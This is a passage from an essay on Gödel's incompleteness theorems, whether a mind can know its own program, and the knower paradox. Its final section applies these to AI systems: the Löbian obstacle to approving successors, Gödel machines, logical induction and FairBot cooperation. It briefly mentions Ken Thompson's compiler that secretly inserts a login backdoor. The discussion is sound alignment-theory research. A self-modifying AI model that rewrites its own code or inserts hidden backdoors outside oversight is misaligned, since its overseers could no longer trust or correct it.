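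McDermott concludes that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for the eleven years before Heawood published the flaw in Kempe's proof, and that there is no reason to think any other period is different. The contradiction comes from a step in the proof, since the theorem itself is true. Anyone who accepted the proof was committed to the claim that Kempe's method of recolouring maps always works. Heawood described a map on which it fails, so the axioms of mathematics refute that claim.

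Penrose can reply that Heawood corrected the error, and the community's program should print only what survives correction. But it is hard to say when a result has survived. McDermott points out that some published errors have gone unnoticed for more than a hundred years. To make survival definite, he imagines giving mathematicians a problem about whether a short program stops. They have 500 years to solve it and another 500 to look for a mistake, and if they still stand by their answer, the answer counts as proved. Longer problems get proportionally more time.

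If a program can simulate the community, another program can run the simulation up to each deadline and print the answers the community hasn't withdrawn by then. Without a deadline, the community's output would be whatever it asserts and never withdraws. As with a self-correcting computer, there may be no program that prints exactly those assertions.

Suppose the community never makes a mistake under McDermott's rule. Gödel's reasoning then yields a true statement that the simulation doesn't print, but finding it requires the community's program. McDermott imagines that AI has succeeded completely and you are holding a disc with a computerized Gauss on it. The disc wouldn't be enough, because the program would have to include the other mathematicians and much of their environment, as with Penrose's robots, and you would have to prove that chance could never lead them to a false verdict. McDermott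 conjectures that we could never rule out that both the simulation and the real community sometimes err.

Disagreements about axioms cause trouble even if nobody makes mistakes. Avron considers a strong axiom about infinite sets that Penrose doubts but another mathematician sees to be true. She then also knows that set theory with this axiom added is consistent, which amounts to knowing that a certain computation never stops. Penrose has no way of knowing that the computation never stops. By his own argument, her mind surpasses his, so no single program matches them both. Penrose had dismissed such disagreements as esoteric questions about very large sets, though he admitted in a footnote that this might overstate the case.

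One could define the community's output as everything that any member can prove. If there are finitely many members and a program matches each, a single program can run all of theirs in turn and print the combined results. One could instead include only what every member accepts, which might be very little if some members reject infinite sets. Neither set need match any one member's output, and Avron stresses that a result about what mathematicians can prove together does not establish anything about the mind of a particular mathematician. Gödel told Wang that he meant an individual mind of unlimited life span, which he distinguished from the collective mind of the species.

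### What one member could know

Whether a member could know the community's program depends on whether her proofs count as the community's. If all of them do, then by Benacerraf's argument she cannot prove which program the community runs, any more than the community as a whole can.

A member of the community may do better if its output includes only what its members generally endorse. Suppose that they endorse exactly the theorems of set theory, and that she alone accepts a strong additional axiom. She may be able to use this axiom to prove that set theory is consistent, which the community can't do. Although she belongs to the community, she is in the same position as an outsider with stronger axioms. She would need evidence to learn that her colleagues endorse these theorems and no others.

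### Growth by new axioms

Communities and individuals also acquire new axioms. Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, explains that if "can prove" means only that a suitable finite proof exists, then a program can print everything a person can prove. Gödel wasn't satisfied with such a reading, because "the mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing".

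Antonutti Marfori and Horsten assume that the community matches some program at every moment but keeps discovering new axioms forever. For example, in year n it might adopt as an axiom either "program n stops" or "program n never stops", whichever is true. After any number of years it would have adopted only finitely many new axioms, so some program would print everything it could prove by then. But over its whole future the community would settle whether each program stops, which no program can do.

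The example doesn't explain how the community would keep choosing the right axiom. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten claim only that their idealization doesn't rule out such a future. A mechanist who thinks a program could simulate the mathematicians and everything that influences them will deny that such a future is possible, because that program could print every axiom they ever adopt.

A mind that grows can learn which program it used to run. Avron imagines that Lucas learns, from his creator or from very good experimental data, which formal system contained exactly what he could have known some years before. As with the outsider's announcements, what he learns takes him beyond the system it describes. A developing mind might identify each of its programs in this way, but by then it would no longer be running the program it had identified.

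### A theorem for people who make mistakes

Charlesworth's theorem doesn't assume an idealized mathematician. Its agent can be anything that takes questions and may give answers, each coded as a number, such as a person, a group of people or a person with memory chips implanted in the brain. The agent can contradict itself, and more than 99% of its answers can be wrong. It also doesn't have to accept what follows logically from its answers.

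The theorem makes the blind spot mentioned earlier precise. For any agent, either no program exactly simulates its answers, or there is a particular program such that the agent can't correctly answer whether it stops. In the second case, anyone who has the code of a program S that simulates the agent can write such a program, D. D runs S on the question of whether D will stop, then does the opposite of what S answers. If S answers that D stops, D runs for ever. If S answers that D never stops, D stops. If S never answers, D waits for ever. S therefore never gives the right answer about D, and neither does the agent.

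An inconsistent agent that declares every statement true would be right about every true one. To prevent an agent from succeeding this way, Charlesworth requires it to choose between "D stops" and "D never stops" and counts only its first answer. He also specifies the code used to present D, since an inconsistent agent might give opposite answers about the same program under two different codes.

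This theorem assumes far less than Benacerraf's argument, but it doesn't show that you can't identify your program. Suppose a scan convinces you that S simulates you. You can write D, and if you are right about S, you know that you will never give the correct answer about D, just as McCullough's subject couldn't truthfully press either button. But you haven't contradicted yourself, and you have no reason to give up your belief about S.

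For an actual person, the blind spot may simply be due to length. D contains S, and a program that simulates a brain is probably too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so most of us would fail to answer the question because we could not finish reading it.

### Which limit applies to you

The strongest unknowability result is the one for the idealized mathematician, because Reinhardt's theorem derives it from exact axioms. The result also limits actual people. An idealized version of you, with unlimited time and no mistakes, can give every correct proof that you can. If she satisfies the axioms, she can't prove that a particular program prints exactly what she can prove, even if it does, so you can't prove that it matches what she can prove either.

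But someone who asks which program is running in her head usually means the program of a brain that gets tired, forgets things and sometimes contradicts itself. The unknowability result doesn't cover that program. She would learn about it from scans and experiments, as she learns about the rest of her body, and the incompleteness theorems don't prevent her from identifying it. Charlesworth's theorem does apply to her as she is, and it implies that if she finds her program, she can construct from it a question that she will answer wrongly or not at all.

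## Whether a mind can coherently know that all its proofs are correct

The axioms for the idealized mathematician include the claim that she knows that whatever she proves is true. Benacerraf's argument, Reinhardt's theorem and Penrose's arguments all use the same principle. The principle leads to a contradiction when combined with some ordinary reasoning, though it looks harmless because nobody can prove a falsehood in Benacerraf's sense of "prove". The contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption about machines.

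### Benacerraf's appendix

Benacerraf derives the contradiction in the appendix to his paper. He constructs a sentence H in the same way as Gödel's sentence G, but with "you can prove" in place of "program e prints". Arithmetic proves that H is true exactly when you can't prove H.

1. H is true exactly when you can't prove H.
2. If you can prove H, then H is true, because whatever you can prove is true.
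3. From 1 and 2, if you can prove H, then you can't prove H.
4. So you can't prove H.
5. From 1 and 4, H is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 are a proof of H, and you have just followed it. So you can prove H, which contradicts line 4.

Line 6 assumes that you can prove whatever you have just derived from things you can prove. Benacerraf had relied on the same assumption in his main argument when he counted the consistency of S* among the things you can prove.

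The appendix casts doubt on Benacerraf's main result. He had derived a contradiction from three assumptions about a program e and concluded that they are not all true. But if the background principles already contradict one another, they yield a contradiction whatever we assume about e, so we learn nothing about e from the contradiction. Benacerraf recognized this problem. He hoped that the principles would survive "sufficiently intact" to preserve his argument, and left the question for another paper.

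### The knower paradox

In a note, Benacerraf refers to a similar paradox about knowledge that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. They found it while studying the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that on the morning of the exam the students won't know it is coming. *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017) explains that the paradox arises if the teacher is taken to add "or else you can't know the very sentence I'm uttering right now". Later writers kept only this addition, and the result is now called the knower paradox.

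Jerzak also gives a version in plain English, in which the first starred sentence on a page is "You don't know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading." If you knew it, it would be true, so you wouldn't know it. Therefore you don't know it. But that is what the sentence states, and since you have worked this out, you apparently do know it.

The English version avoids an objection to the arithmetical one. In arithmetic, the premise in line 2 has a form like "if you can prove sentence number 587, then H", except that H is written out in full and the number is far larger. To know this, you need to know both what "prove" means and that 587 is the number of H, which depends on an arbitrary code. Jerzak doubts that actual people know such things. But an idealized mathematician could calculate the number, and in the English version a reader can see which sentence is starred by looking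 at the page.

The paradox depends on three principles: whatever you know is true, you can know that whatever you know is true, and you can extend your knowledge by simple deductions. Hardly anyone rejects the first. Maitzen argued in 1998 for rejecting the third, and Cross replied in 2001 that it was better to reject the second. Benacerraf's main argument also depends on the third principle.

He might lose less by giving up the second principle. H is about your own proofs, whereas G is a statement of pure arithmetic. Alexander's seven-step proof that you can't know your own program only requires you to know that if you can prove G, then G is true. So perhaps you could still claim to know that your proofs in arithmetic are correct, without claiming the same for your proofs about yourself. That would block the six-line argument above and preserve Benacerraf's conclusion.

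### A reasoner who is certain of being consistent

This compromise runs into a second argument, which Chalmers published in 1995. He adapted it from a result of Löb's at the suggestion of Daryl McCullough. It considers a reasoner who may or may not be a machine and who knows ordinary arithmetic. "Believes" here covers only what she can assert with complete certainty. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

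- If she can assert something, she can also assert that she believes it.
- She can assert that if she believes A and believes that A implies B, then she believes B.
- She can assert that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She can assert that she doesn't believe that 0 = 1.

Now let J be a sentence for which arithmetic proves that J is true exactly when she doesn't believe J.

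1. Suppose she believes J. She also believes that J implies that she doesn't believe J, so she believes that she doesn't believe J.
2. By the third assumption, she also believes that she does believe J.
3. She therefore believes a contradiction, and so believes that 0 = 1.
4. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she can assert that if she believes J, she believes that 0 = 1.
5. By the fourth assumption, she can assert that she doesn't believe that 0 = 1. So she can assert that she doesn't believe J, and therefore she can assert J.
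6. By the first assumption, she can then assert that she does believe J. She has contradicted herself.

This argument only requires her to be certain that she doesn't believe the arithmetical sentence "0 = 1", not that her beliefs be true. Anyone who knows that their proofs in arithmetic are correct can have that certainty, so the compromise fails if the reasoner can also reflect on her beliefs in the other three ways.

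These three ways of reflecting correspond to the facts about "program e prints" that the usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem relies on. Those facts hold for a program that prints enough arithmetic because arithmetic can describe the program's runs. Their counterparts hold for the reasoner because she thinks about what she believes. If Chalmers is right, the theorem's limit also applies to anyone who reflects in these ways, machine or not. Benacerraf had taken it to apply only to formal systems.

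In his "I am F" argument, Penrose supposes that you know which program you are running, derives a contradiction, and concludes that you are not running one. Chalmers replies that a similar contradiction arises without supposing any program, so the contradiction is no evidence against your running one. He attributes it to your certainty that you are consistent.

One could blame one of the other assumptions instead, since actual people often fail to notice what follows from their beliefs and can be wrong about what they believe. But the assumptions are about an idealized mathematician without these failings, and Chalmers points out that Penrose makes them himself.

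If we follow Chalmers and give up the certainty that all our proofs are correct, Benacerraf's conclusion loses its support. Alexander's machine knows exactly which program it is, and it avoids the problem because it doesn't know that it is reliable. Gödel remarked to Wang that either we don't know the exact specification of the computer or we don't know that it works correctly. A reasoner of Chalmers's kind doesn't know that she works correctly, so the remark implies nothing about whether she can know her program.

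### Keeping K from applying to itself

Logicians usually avoid the contradiction by restricting the language. In epistemic arithmetic, K is an operator like "not", which goes in front of a sentence to make a longer one. To construct H, we needed a predicate, a phrase such as "you can prove sentence number x", in which x could be replaced by H's own number. As an operator, K has no place for a number. H can't be the sentence ¬KH, because ¬KH is longer than H, and the axioms provide no other sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability.

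Koellner explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that he has to treat K as an operator rather than a predicate, because results by Gödel, Myhill, Montague and Thomason show that the axioms would otherwise be inconsistent. Reinhardt's and Carlson's consistency theorems depend on this choice. If K were a predicate governed by the same axioms, every statement would be inconsistent with them, including mechanism.

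Jerzak notes that this restriction rules out general statements such as "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too", because the operator K has to be put in front of a particular sentence. For the same reason, Reinhardt and Carlson had to state mechanism one formula at a time. Koellner's truth predicate makes such statements possible again, but it applies only to sentences that don't contain it, so it doesn't apply to a new version of H written with that predicate.

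Jerzak doesn't think the operator explains what went wrong, because adding axioms for self-reference can bring it back. The starred sentence can also still be stated in English. I think Jerzak is right, but the restriction is good enough for Benacerraf's purpose. It lets us describe without contradiction a mind that knows its arithmetic is correct, and then ask whether that mind could know its program.

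The mind couldn't know which program it is running, because that knowledge would undo the restriction. Arithmetic already has the predicate "program e prints sentence number x", including the gap for x. If you knew that e prints exactly what you can prove, that predicate would be another way of writing "you can prove sentence number x". G would then be true exactly when you can't prove it, and you would know this, so G could replace H in the argument. Alexander's seven steps are the six lines of the appendix with this substitution.

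Benacerraf's conclusion still holds after this repair, which also helps explain it. If K is an operator, a mind can know that it is always right as long as it has no arithmetical description that it knows to fit its own proofs. Knowing its program would give it such a description. Stern makes a similar point in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* about a mind that matches some system without knowing which. The mind might establish that the system is sound without realizing that it has established its own soundness, and this may save it from inconsistency. Benacerraf himself wrote that he could go on proving his own consistency because he didn't know his program.

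### Whether the concepts are at fault

In a 2025 blog post, Schwarz argues that the assumptions behind the knower paradox are built into the concept of mathematical knowledge, much as the concept of truth includes the principle that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. Because such assumptions lead to contradictions, he calls the concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief subtly inconsistent. They cause no problems in most contexts, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument can rest on them.

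For belief, he improves on Chalmers's argument by not assuming that people believe what follows from their beliefs. He considers everything that follows from your beliefs together with the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose that whenever you believe something, you also believe that you believe it. Then if your beliefs and the axioms together imply that "0 = 1" doesn't follow from them, your beliefs are inconsistent with the axioms.

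A commenter objected that a symbol K added to arithmetic might not mean the same as the English word "know", even if it obeyed all the right axioms. Schwarz replied that he was only trying to add a word with that meaning, not to define knowledge by axioms. If adding such a word were impossible, no language could contain both elementary arithmetic and a word for knowledge.

Another reader suggested that the paradoxical sentence may be too complicated for us to grasp. Even in a convenient notation, it might run to a dozen lines. Someone who followed the proof would know that the sentence on the page was true, but might not understand it well enough to know what it states. The reader conceded that the paradox would return for cleverer beings who could grasp the sentence, and the idealized mathematician is such a being.

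The same reader had a better objection, that the paradox about knowledge is really about truth. To know something, you need it to be true and you need to meet some further condition, such as having good reasons to believe it. If we replace that condition with an irrelevant one, such as that nobody has written the sentence in giant neon letters on the far side of the moon, much the same reasoning proves that somebody has written a certain sentence there. The concept of neon lettering is clearly not to blame for this result, so the concept of knowledge may not be to blame for the original paradox.

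Schwarz accepted that paradox isn't very surprising in a notion that includes truth, and he is interested in belief partly because it doesn't include truth. But his result about belief seems to me less paradoxical than the one about knowledge. We take the second incompleteness theorem to show that a consistent system can't prove something we might have expected it to prove, not that "provable from the axioms of arithmetic" is an inconsistent concept. We could draw the same lesson about people.

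If Schwarz is right about knowledge, Benacerraf's conclusion is doubtful when "know" has its everyday meaning. But mathematicians can speak precisely about true sentences of arithmetic even though the everyday notion of truth leads to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Similarly, the result about the operator K is a theorem whatever problems the everyday notion of knowledge has. Someone who applies it to human knowledge has to argue that K is close enough to what we meant by "know".

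Jerzak instead rejects the inference in line 4 of the appendix, from the fact that "you can prove H" leads to its own denial to the conclusion "you can't prove H". In the logic he prefers, a sentence can have a value halfway between true and false, and such a sentence can lead to a contradiction without its negation being true. He can therefore keep all three principles. Arithmetical sentences are still either true or false, so the seven steps about G remain valid. But in his models the mind knows every mathematical truth, so no program matches it, and Benacerraf's conclusion holds only because there is no program to identify.

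### Gödel's hope

Gödel told Wang that if someone could resolve the paradoxes about notions such as proof and knowledge, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". Until then, he thought he could claim only his disjunction.

Koellner and Stern each tried an approach that fits the neon example, tracing the paradoxes to truth and combining K with a consistent theory of a truth predicate that can apply to sentences containing it. Koellner found that one such theory proves Gödel's disjunction but can't prove or refute either half, and that Penrose's "I am F" argument is invalid in it. In *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?*, Stern (2018) found another theory that proves that no program matches the mind, if all the programs considered use classical logic, but can't prove that this conclusion is true.

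Stern himself finds his proof unconvincing because it exploits a defect in the theory, so Gödel's hope remains unfulfilled. The theory proves the sentence "either the liar sentence or its negation" and also proves that this sentence is not true. In *On Classical Determinate Truth*, Castaldo and Nicolai (2025) have since proposed theories of truth without this mismatch.

Benacerraf's conclusion holds up better. In Stern's framework, you count a sentence as proved only when you have proved that it is true, and deriving it isn't enough. You can derive H but not that H is true, so H doesn't count as proved and line 6 fails. Benacerraf gave similar advice to Maud, his theorem-proving machine, which could convince itself of its Gödel sentence as long as it didn't mistake this for a proof. But the distinction makes no difference for G, because in pure arithmetic anyone who derives a sentence can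 also derive that it is true. So if you could prove that e is your program, you could derive G, count it as proved, and conclude that e prints it, which would make G false.

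## What an AI system could prove about its own code

An AI system doesn't need a brain scan to find its program. Its developers can simply give it the files that contain its source code and, if it is a neural network, its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. But having these files is only one of three things the system might know about itself. It might know

- the text of its program,
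- that this text is what it is running, and
- that the program never asserts a falsehood.

Which program a system is running is a fact about a physical computer. The source file the system reads could be an old version, or somebody could have altered the copy in memory. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that adds a secret password to the login program, leaving no trace in the source code of either. A system can collect evidence that it is running the code it has read. It can prove this mathematically only if its axioms already describe the hardware and its contents, and the proof is no more reliable than those axioms.

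Today's language models can't have the third kind of knowledge, that everything they assert is true, because they sometimes assert falsehoods. Gödel's theorems matter more for a stricter design, in which a system A asserts a sentence only after checking a proof of it in a theory T that contains arithmetic and proves only truths. Like Alexander's machine, A can have the first two kinds of knowledge and lack the third.

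### What it can prove by running and reading the code

A can prove the result of any computation that finishes, since the record of the run serves as a proof. A can also prove some things about all its future runs. For example, if A prints a sentence only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of it in T, A can prove from its code that it will assert only theorems of T. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can write a particular program so that the proof is easy.

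A can't prove in T that the theorems of T are all true, because it would then have proved that T is consistent. For any given number n, it can prove the weaker claim that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. But T never proves the single statement that this holds for every n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that these proofs must get longer as n grows, with the proof for n needing at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above zero. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open question.

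Predicting its own choices is a different problem for A. It can't predict them by running a copy of itself on the same question, because the copy would have to run another copy, and so on. As with Charlesworth's program D, a prediction will also be wrong if the program then does the opposite.

Duclaux and colleagues use a subtler program of this kind, AntiBot, which chooses between two actions, C and D. It searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that shows it will choose D. If it finds one, it chooses C. Otherwise, it chooses D.

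1. Suppose AntiBot finds such a proof. It then chooses C, so the proof has established a falsehood. But the theory proves only truths.
2. So AntiBot finds no proof, and it chooses D.
3. "AntiBot chooses D" is therefore true, but has no proof of up to k symbols.

It does have a longer proof, which goes through the whole search and shows that the search fails. Anyone with a higher length limit can find that proof before AntiBot chooses. The theory can prove this truth, unlike the consistency of T, but AntiBot can't find the proof within its own limit.

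### Why a prover can't approve its equal

Suppose people ask A to do things, and it carries out a request exactly when it finds a proof in T that doing so is safe. "Safe" can mean whatever the designers want, as long as the language of T can express it. Someone offers to replace A with B, which follows the same rule and uses the same theory but searches for proofs a thousand times faster. A will agree only if it can prove that everything B does will be safe.

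In a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why A can't prove this, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

1. A can read B's code and prove that B will carry out a request exactly when it finds a proof in T that the request is safe.
2. To approve B, A therefore has to prove that every request is safe if T proves it safe.
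3. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that this request is safe, then it is safe" only for requests that T proves safe anyway.
4. So A can approve B only if T proves that every request anyone could make is safe. If even one of them is unsafe, T has proved a falsehood.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X" but doesn't prove X. Then T remains consistent if we add the negation of X as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove X, because X would otherwise be true. But "T doesn't prove X" is equivalent to "the enlarged theory is consistent". So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

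A can still approve B if B can only do harmless things, or if A can predict what B will do. But people build better successors to find things their predecessors couldn't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in requiring that a system be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

The obstacle gives A no reason to prefer staying as it is, because an unchanged A would still follow the rule and use T tomorrow, so A can't approve that version either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes this point about a machine considering changes to its source code, since the machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

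The difficulty extends beyond provers like A, as Chalmers's reasoner showed. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), it also arises in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science. These logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves.

### Three rewrites

An AI system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T0 be arithmetic plus enough facts about the world to prove that opening a certain valve is unsafe. Let T1 be T0 with one more axiom, "every request that T0 proves safe is safe". T2 extends T1 with the same axiom about T1, and T3 extends T2 with the same axiom about T2. If T0 proves only truths, so do T1, T2 and T3.

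A system that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, because T3's extra axiom is what the approval requires. That successor can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0.

Suppose the original system and its successor are each asked to start a program that searches for a contradiction in T2 and opens the valve if it finds one. Starting the program is safe exactly when T2 is consistent, which the original system can prove. If T2 were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that opening the valve is safe. The extra axiom would then imply that opening the valve is safe, which is false. So the original system starts the program. Its successor, which uses T2, can't prove that T2 is consistent and has to refuse. The table also covers the corresponding requests about T1 and T0.

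| Version | Theory | Searches it can approve | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T3 | Those in T2, T1 and T0 | Users of T2, T1 or T0 |
| After one rewrite | T2 | Those in T1 and T0 | Users of T1 or T0 |
| After two rewrites | T1 | The one in T0 | Users of T0 |
| After three rewrites | T0 | None of the three | None of these |

Each version may be much faster than the one before, but it can prove less. Starting from a higher theory only allows more rewrites before they run out. Even if the original system combines T0, T1, T2 and all the rest, its first successor has to use a particular one of them, which leaves only finitely many rewrites. As in Alexander's hierarchies of machines, each system can trust only those below it.

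This may matter little in practice. Few useful tasks depend on whether a theory is consistent, and designers who began with the millionth theory in the series would be unlikely to run out of rewrites. The rule's main defect is that it excludes a successor that reasons exactly as well as its predecessor. The number of rewrites allowed also depends on where the designers started, not on how good the successors are.

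*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests another solution, which is to let the second system think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the new part has to submit its proofs to an old part that controls all the actions, the old part can check each proof line by line and needn't trust the new part. But the machine must never replace the old part.

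### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Its initial software has two parts. One interacts with the outside world and can use any standard learning method. The other searches for proofs of statements of the form "replacing my code with this new code now will bring higher utility than leaving it as it is". The designers define utility, for example as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. When the search finds such a proof, the machine replaces its code, possibly including the proof searcher.

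If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching and may find a better replacement later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting isn't worthwhile. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and its definition of utility.

The machine's axioms contain its own initial program, which the recursion theorem suggests is possible. They also describe the hardware. Under one axiom, for example, a 64-bit counter that tracks the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless it is full or the program jumps. From axioms like this, the machine can prove what its code will do. It has the first kind of knowledge completely, and it has the second provided the hardware axioms are true.

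It doesn't have the third. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement. How much this excludes depends on the type of improvement. Suppose the machine can prove that new code will do everything the old code would have done, in half the time. If finishing sooner is worth more, it can approve the change without proving that any of those actions are right, because it is only comparing two versions. But if the new version is better because it will act on proofs the old one would never have found, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will be beneficial, and it then faces the Löbian obstacle.

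Schmidhuber thinks we shouldn't worry about this, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong to me. Programmers adopt most improvements without proof, because they work well in tests. Recent self-modifying coding agents also keep changes that do well on tests.

### Trust without certainty

A system could rely on probabilities instead of proofs, much as programmers rely on tests. Ordinary probability theory is unsuitable for this, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every consequence of a statement as of the statement itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the laws of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of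 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give about a 10% probability that it is a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues' alternative, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 30% will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually lists the theorems of some theory. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits from these prices without also risking unlimited losses. They prove that a program can meet this condition, but not that it can do so quickly.

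The condition implies a form of self-trust. If today's price for a sentence were reliably lower than the price the inductor expected to set next month, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the inductor's current probabilities come to match the ones it expects to have later. Another theorem in the paper shows, roughly, that if the inductor supposes it will one day be more than 90% sure of a sentence, then under that supposition it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 90%.

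This is a weaker form of what A lacked. A needed to know that whatever it will prove is true, while the inductor only expects that whatever it will become confident of is probably true, which Löb's theorem doesn't prevent. Putnam's type of paradox is also less of a problem. Suppose a sentence about each day is true exactly when the inductor gives it less than 50% on that day. The probabilities the inductor gives these sentences approach 50%, and no reasonably fast trader can profit from betting on the small differences that remain.

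However, these guarantees hold only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also doesn't become certain that its theory is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the price of that sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. A theory that proves only truths can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so the result applies to that statement, but it doesn't guarantee that the price will be high.

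*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a reasoner that draws provisional conclusions from arguments and revises them when new arguments appear. Standard set theory proves that it can prove any finite set of its own axioms consistent. Since any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, a reasoner that takes "there is a proof of X" as a reason to believe X can conclude that set theory is probably consistent. A system that accepts only proofs in set theory can't take that step, although it has the same facts. The paper calls it plausible, but doesn't prove, that a reasoner that revises its conclusions in this way could trust itself.

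Trusting one's future beliefs is different from trusting one's future actions. Demski and colleagues consider agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In their simplest case, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which says what to do in response to every possible observation. Some policies include actions that change the rest of the policy. For any such policy, there is another that contains the changed instructions from the start and behaves the same way outwardly without modifying itself. If only outward behaviour affects the results, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

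This argument is sound, and it avoids Löb's theorem because the agent doesn't have to prove anything about its successor's proofs. But Demski and colleagues don't find it very satisfying, because the agent decides everything at once and so has no later decision to trust. They also sketch a result for an agent that decides in each situation as it arises. This result requires the agent to estimate the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

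### Programs that read each other

Löb's theorem has been an obstacle so far, but it can also help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. In the version Duclaux and colleagues use, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who can't influence each other both end up with nothing.

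The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against a copy with an extra blank line. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a better program, FairBot, which cooperates exactly when ordinary arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to have to wait for a proof about the other.

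1. Suppose arithmetic proves X. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and X is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it. Arithmetic therefore proves "if arithmetic proves X, then X".
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves X.
4. Both programs find the proof, and they cooperate.

A couldn't prove the conditional it needed because a proof that a request is safe doesn't make it safe, whereas a proof that the FairBots will cooperate makes them cooperate. The FairBots don't have to recognize each other as copies, and one could be a translation of the other into a different programming language.

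FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths. Arithmetic can't prove this in general. If the opponent always defects, FairBot defects too, because there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate. But to prove that FairBot defects, arithmetic would have to prove that some statement has no proof in arithmetic. That would prove that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't do if it is consistent. FairBot therefore can't prove that it will defect against this opponent, although it can prove that it will cooperate with its copy.

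A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) adapts Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues use a version of FairBot called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. They confirmed in Lean that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough. Nobody has worked out how large k has to be, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

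Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when DupocBot plays its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. Their formal system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap turns each program's search into the other's, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had found a proof that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible if the system proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

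Other games depend on the length of a proof that a search fails. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. Against DupocBot it finds none, so it cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove this within k symbols, which requires proving that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. As with AntiBot, such a proof can be too long for the limit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot finds one, the proof system can also prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about that length. Whether it can is the open question about consistency proofs mentioned earlier, so nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates in this game.

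### Which of these limits are Gödel's

These limits have different causes, so different changes would remove them.

| Limit | Cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A can't prove in T that T proves only truths. | The second incompleteness theorem | Nothing, as long as A uses only T. A stronger theory can prove it. |
| A can't approve a successor that uses T. | Löb's theorem, together with the rule that A acts only on proofs | Letting A act on good evidence |
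| AntiBot can't prove what it will choose. | It acts against any proof it finds, and its search has a limit | A longer search by someone else |
| A can't prove from arithmetic alone that it is running the text in its file. | Arithmetic doesn't describe the computer | Axioms about the hardware, or evidence from inspecting it |

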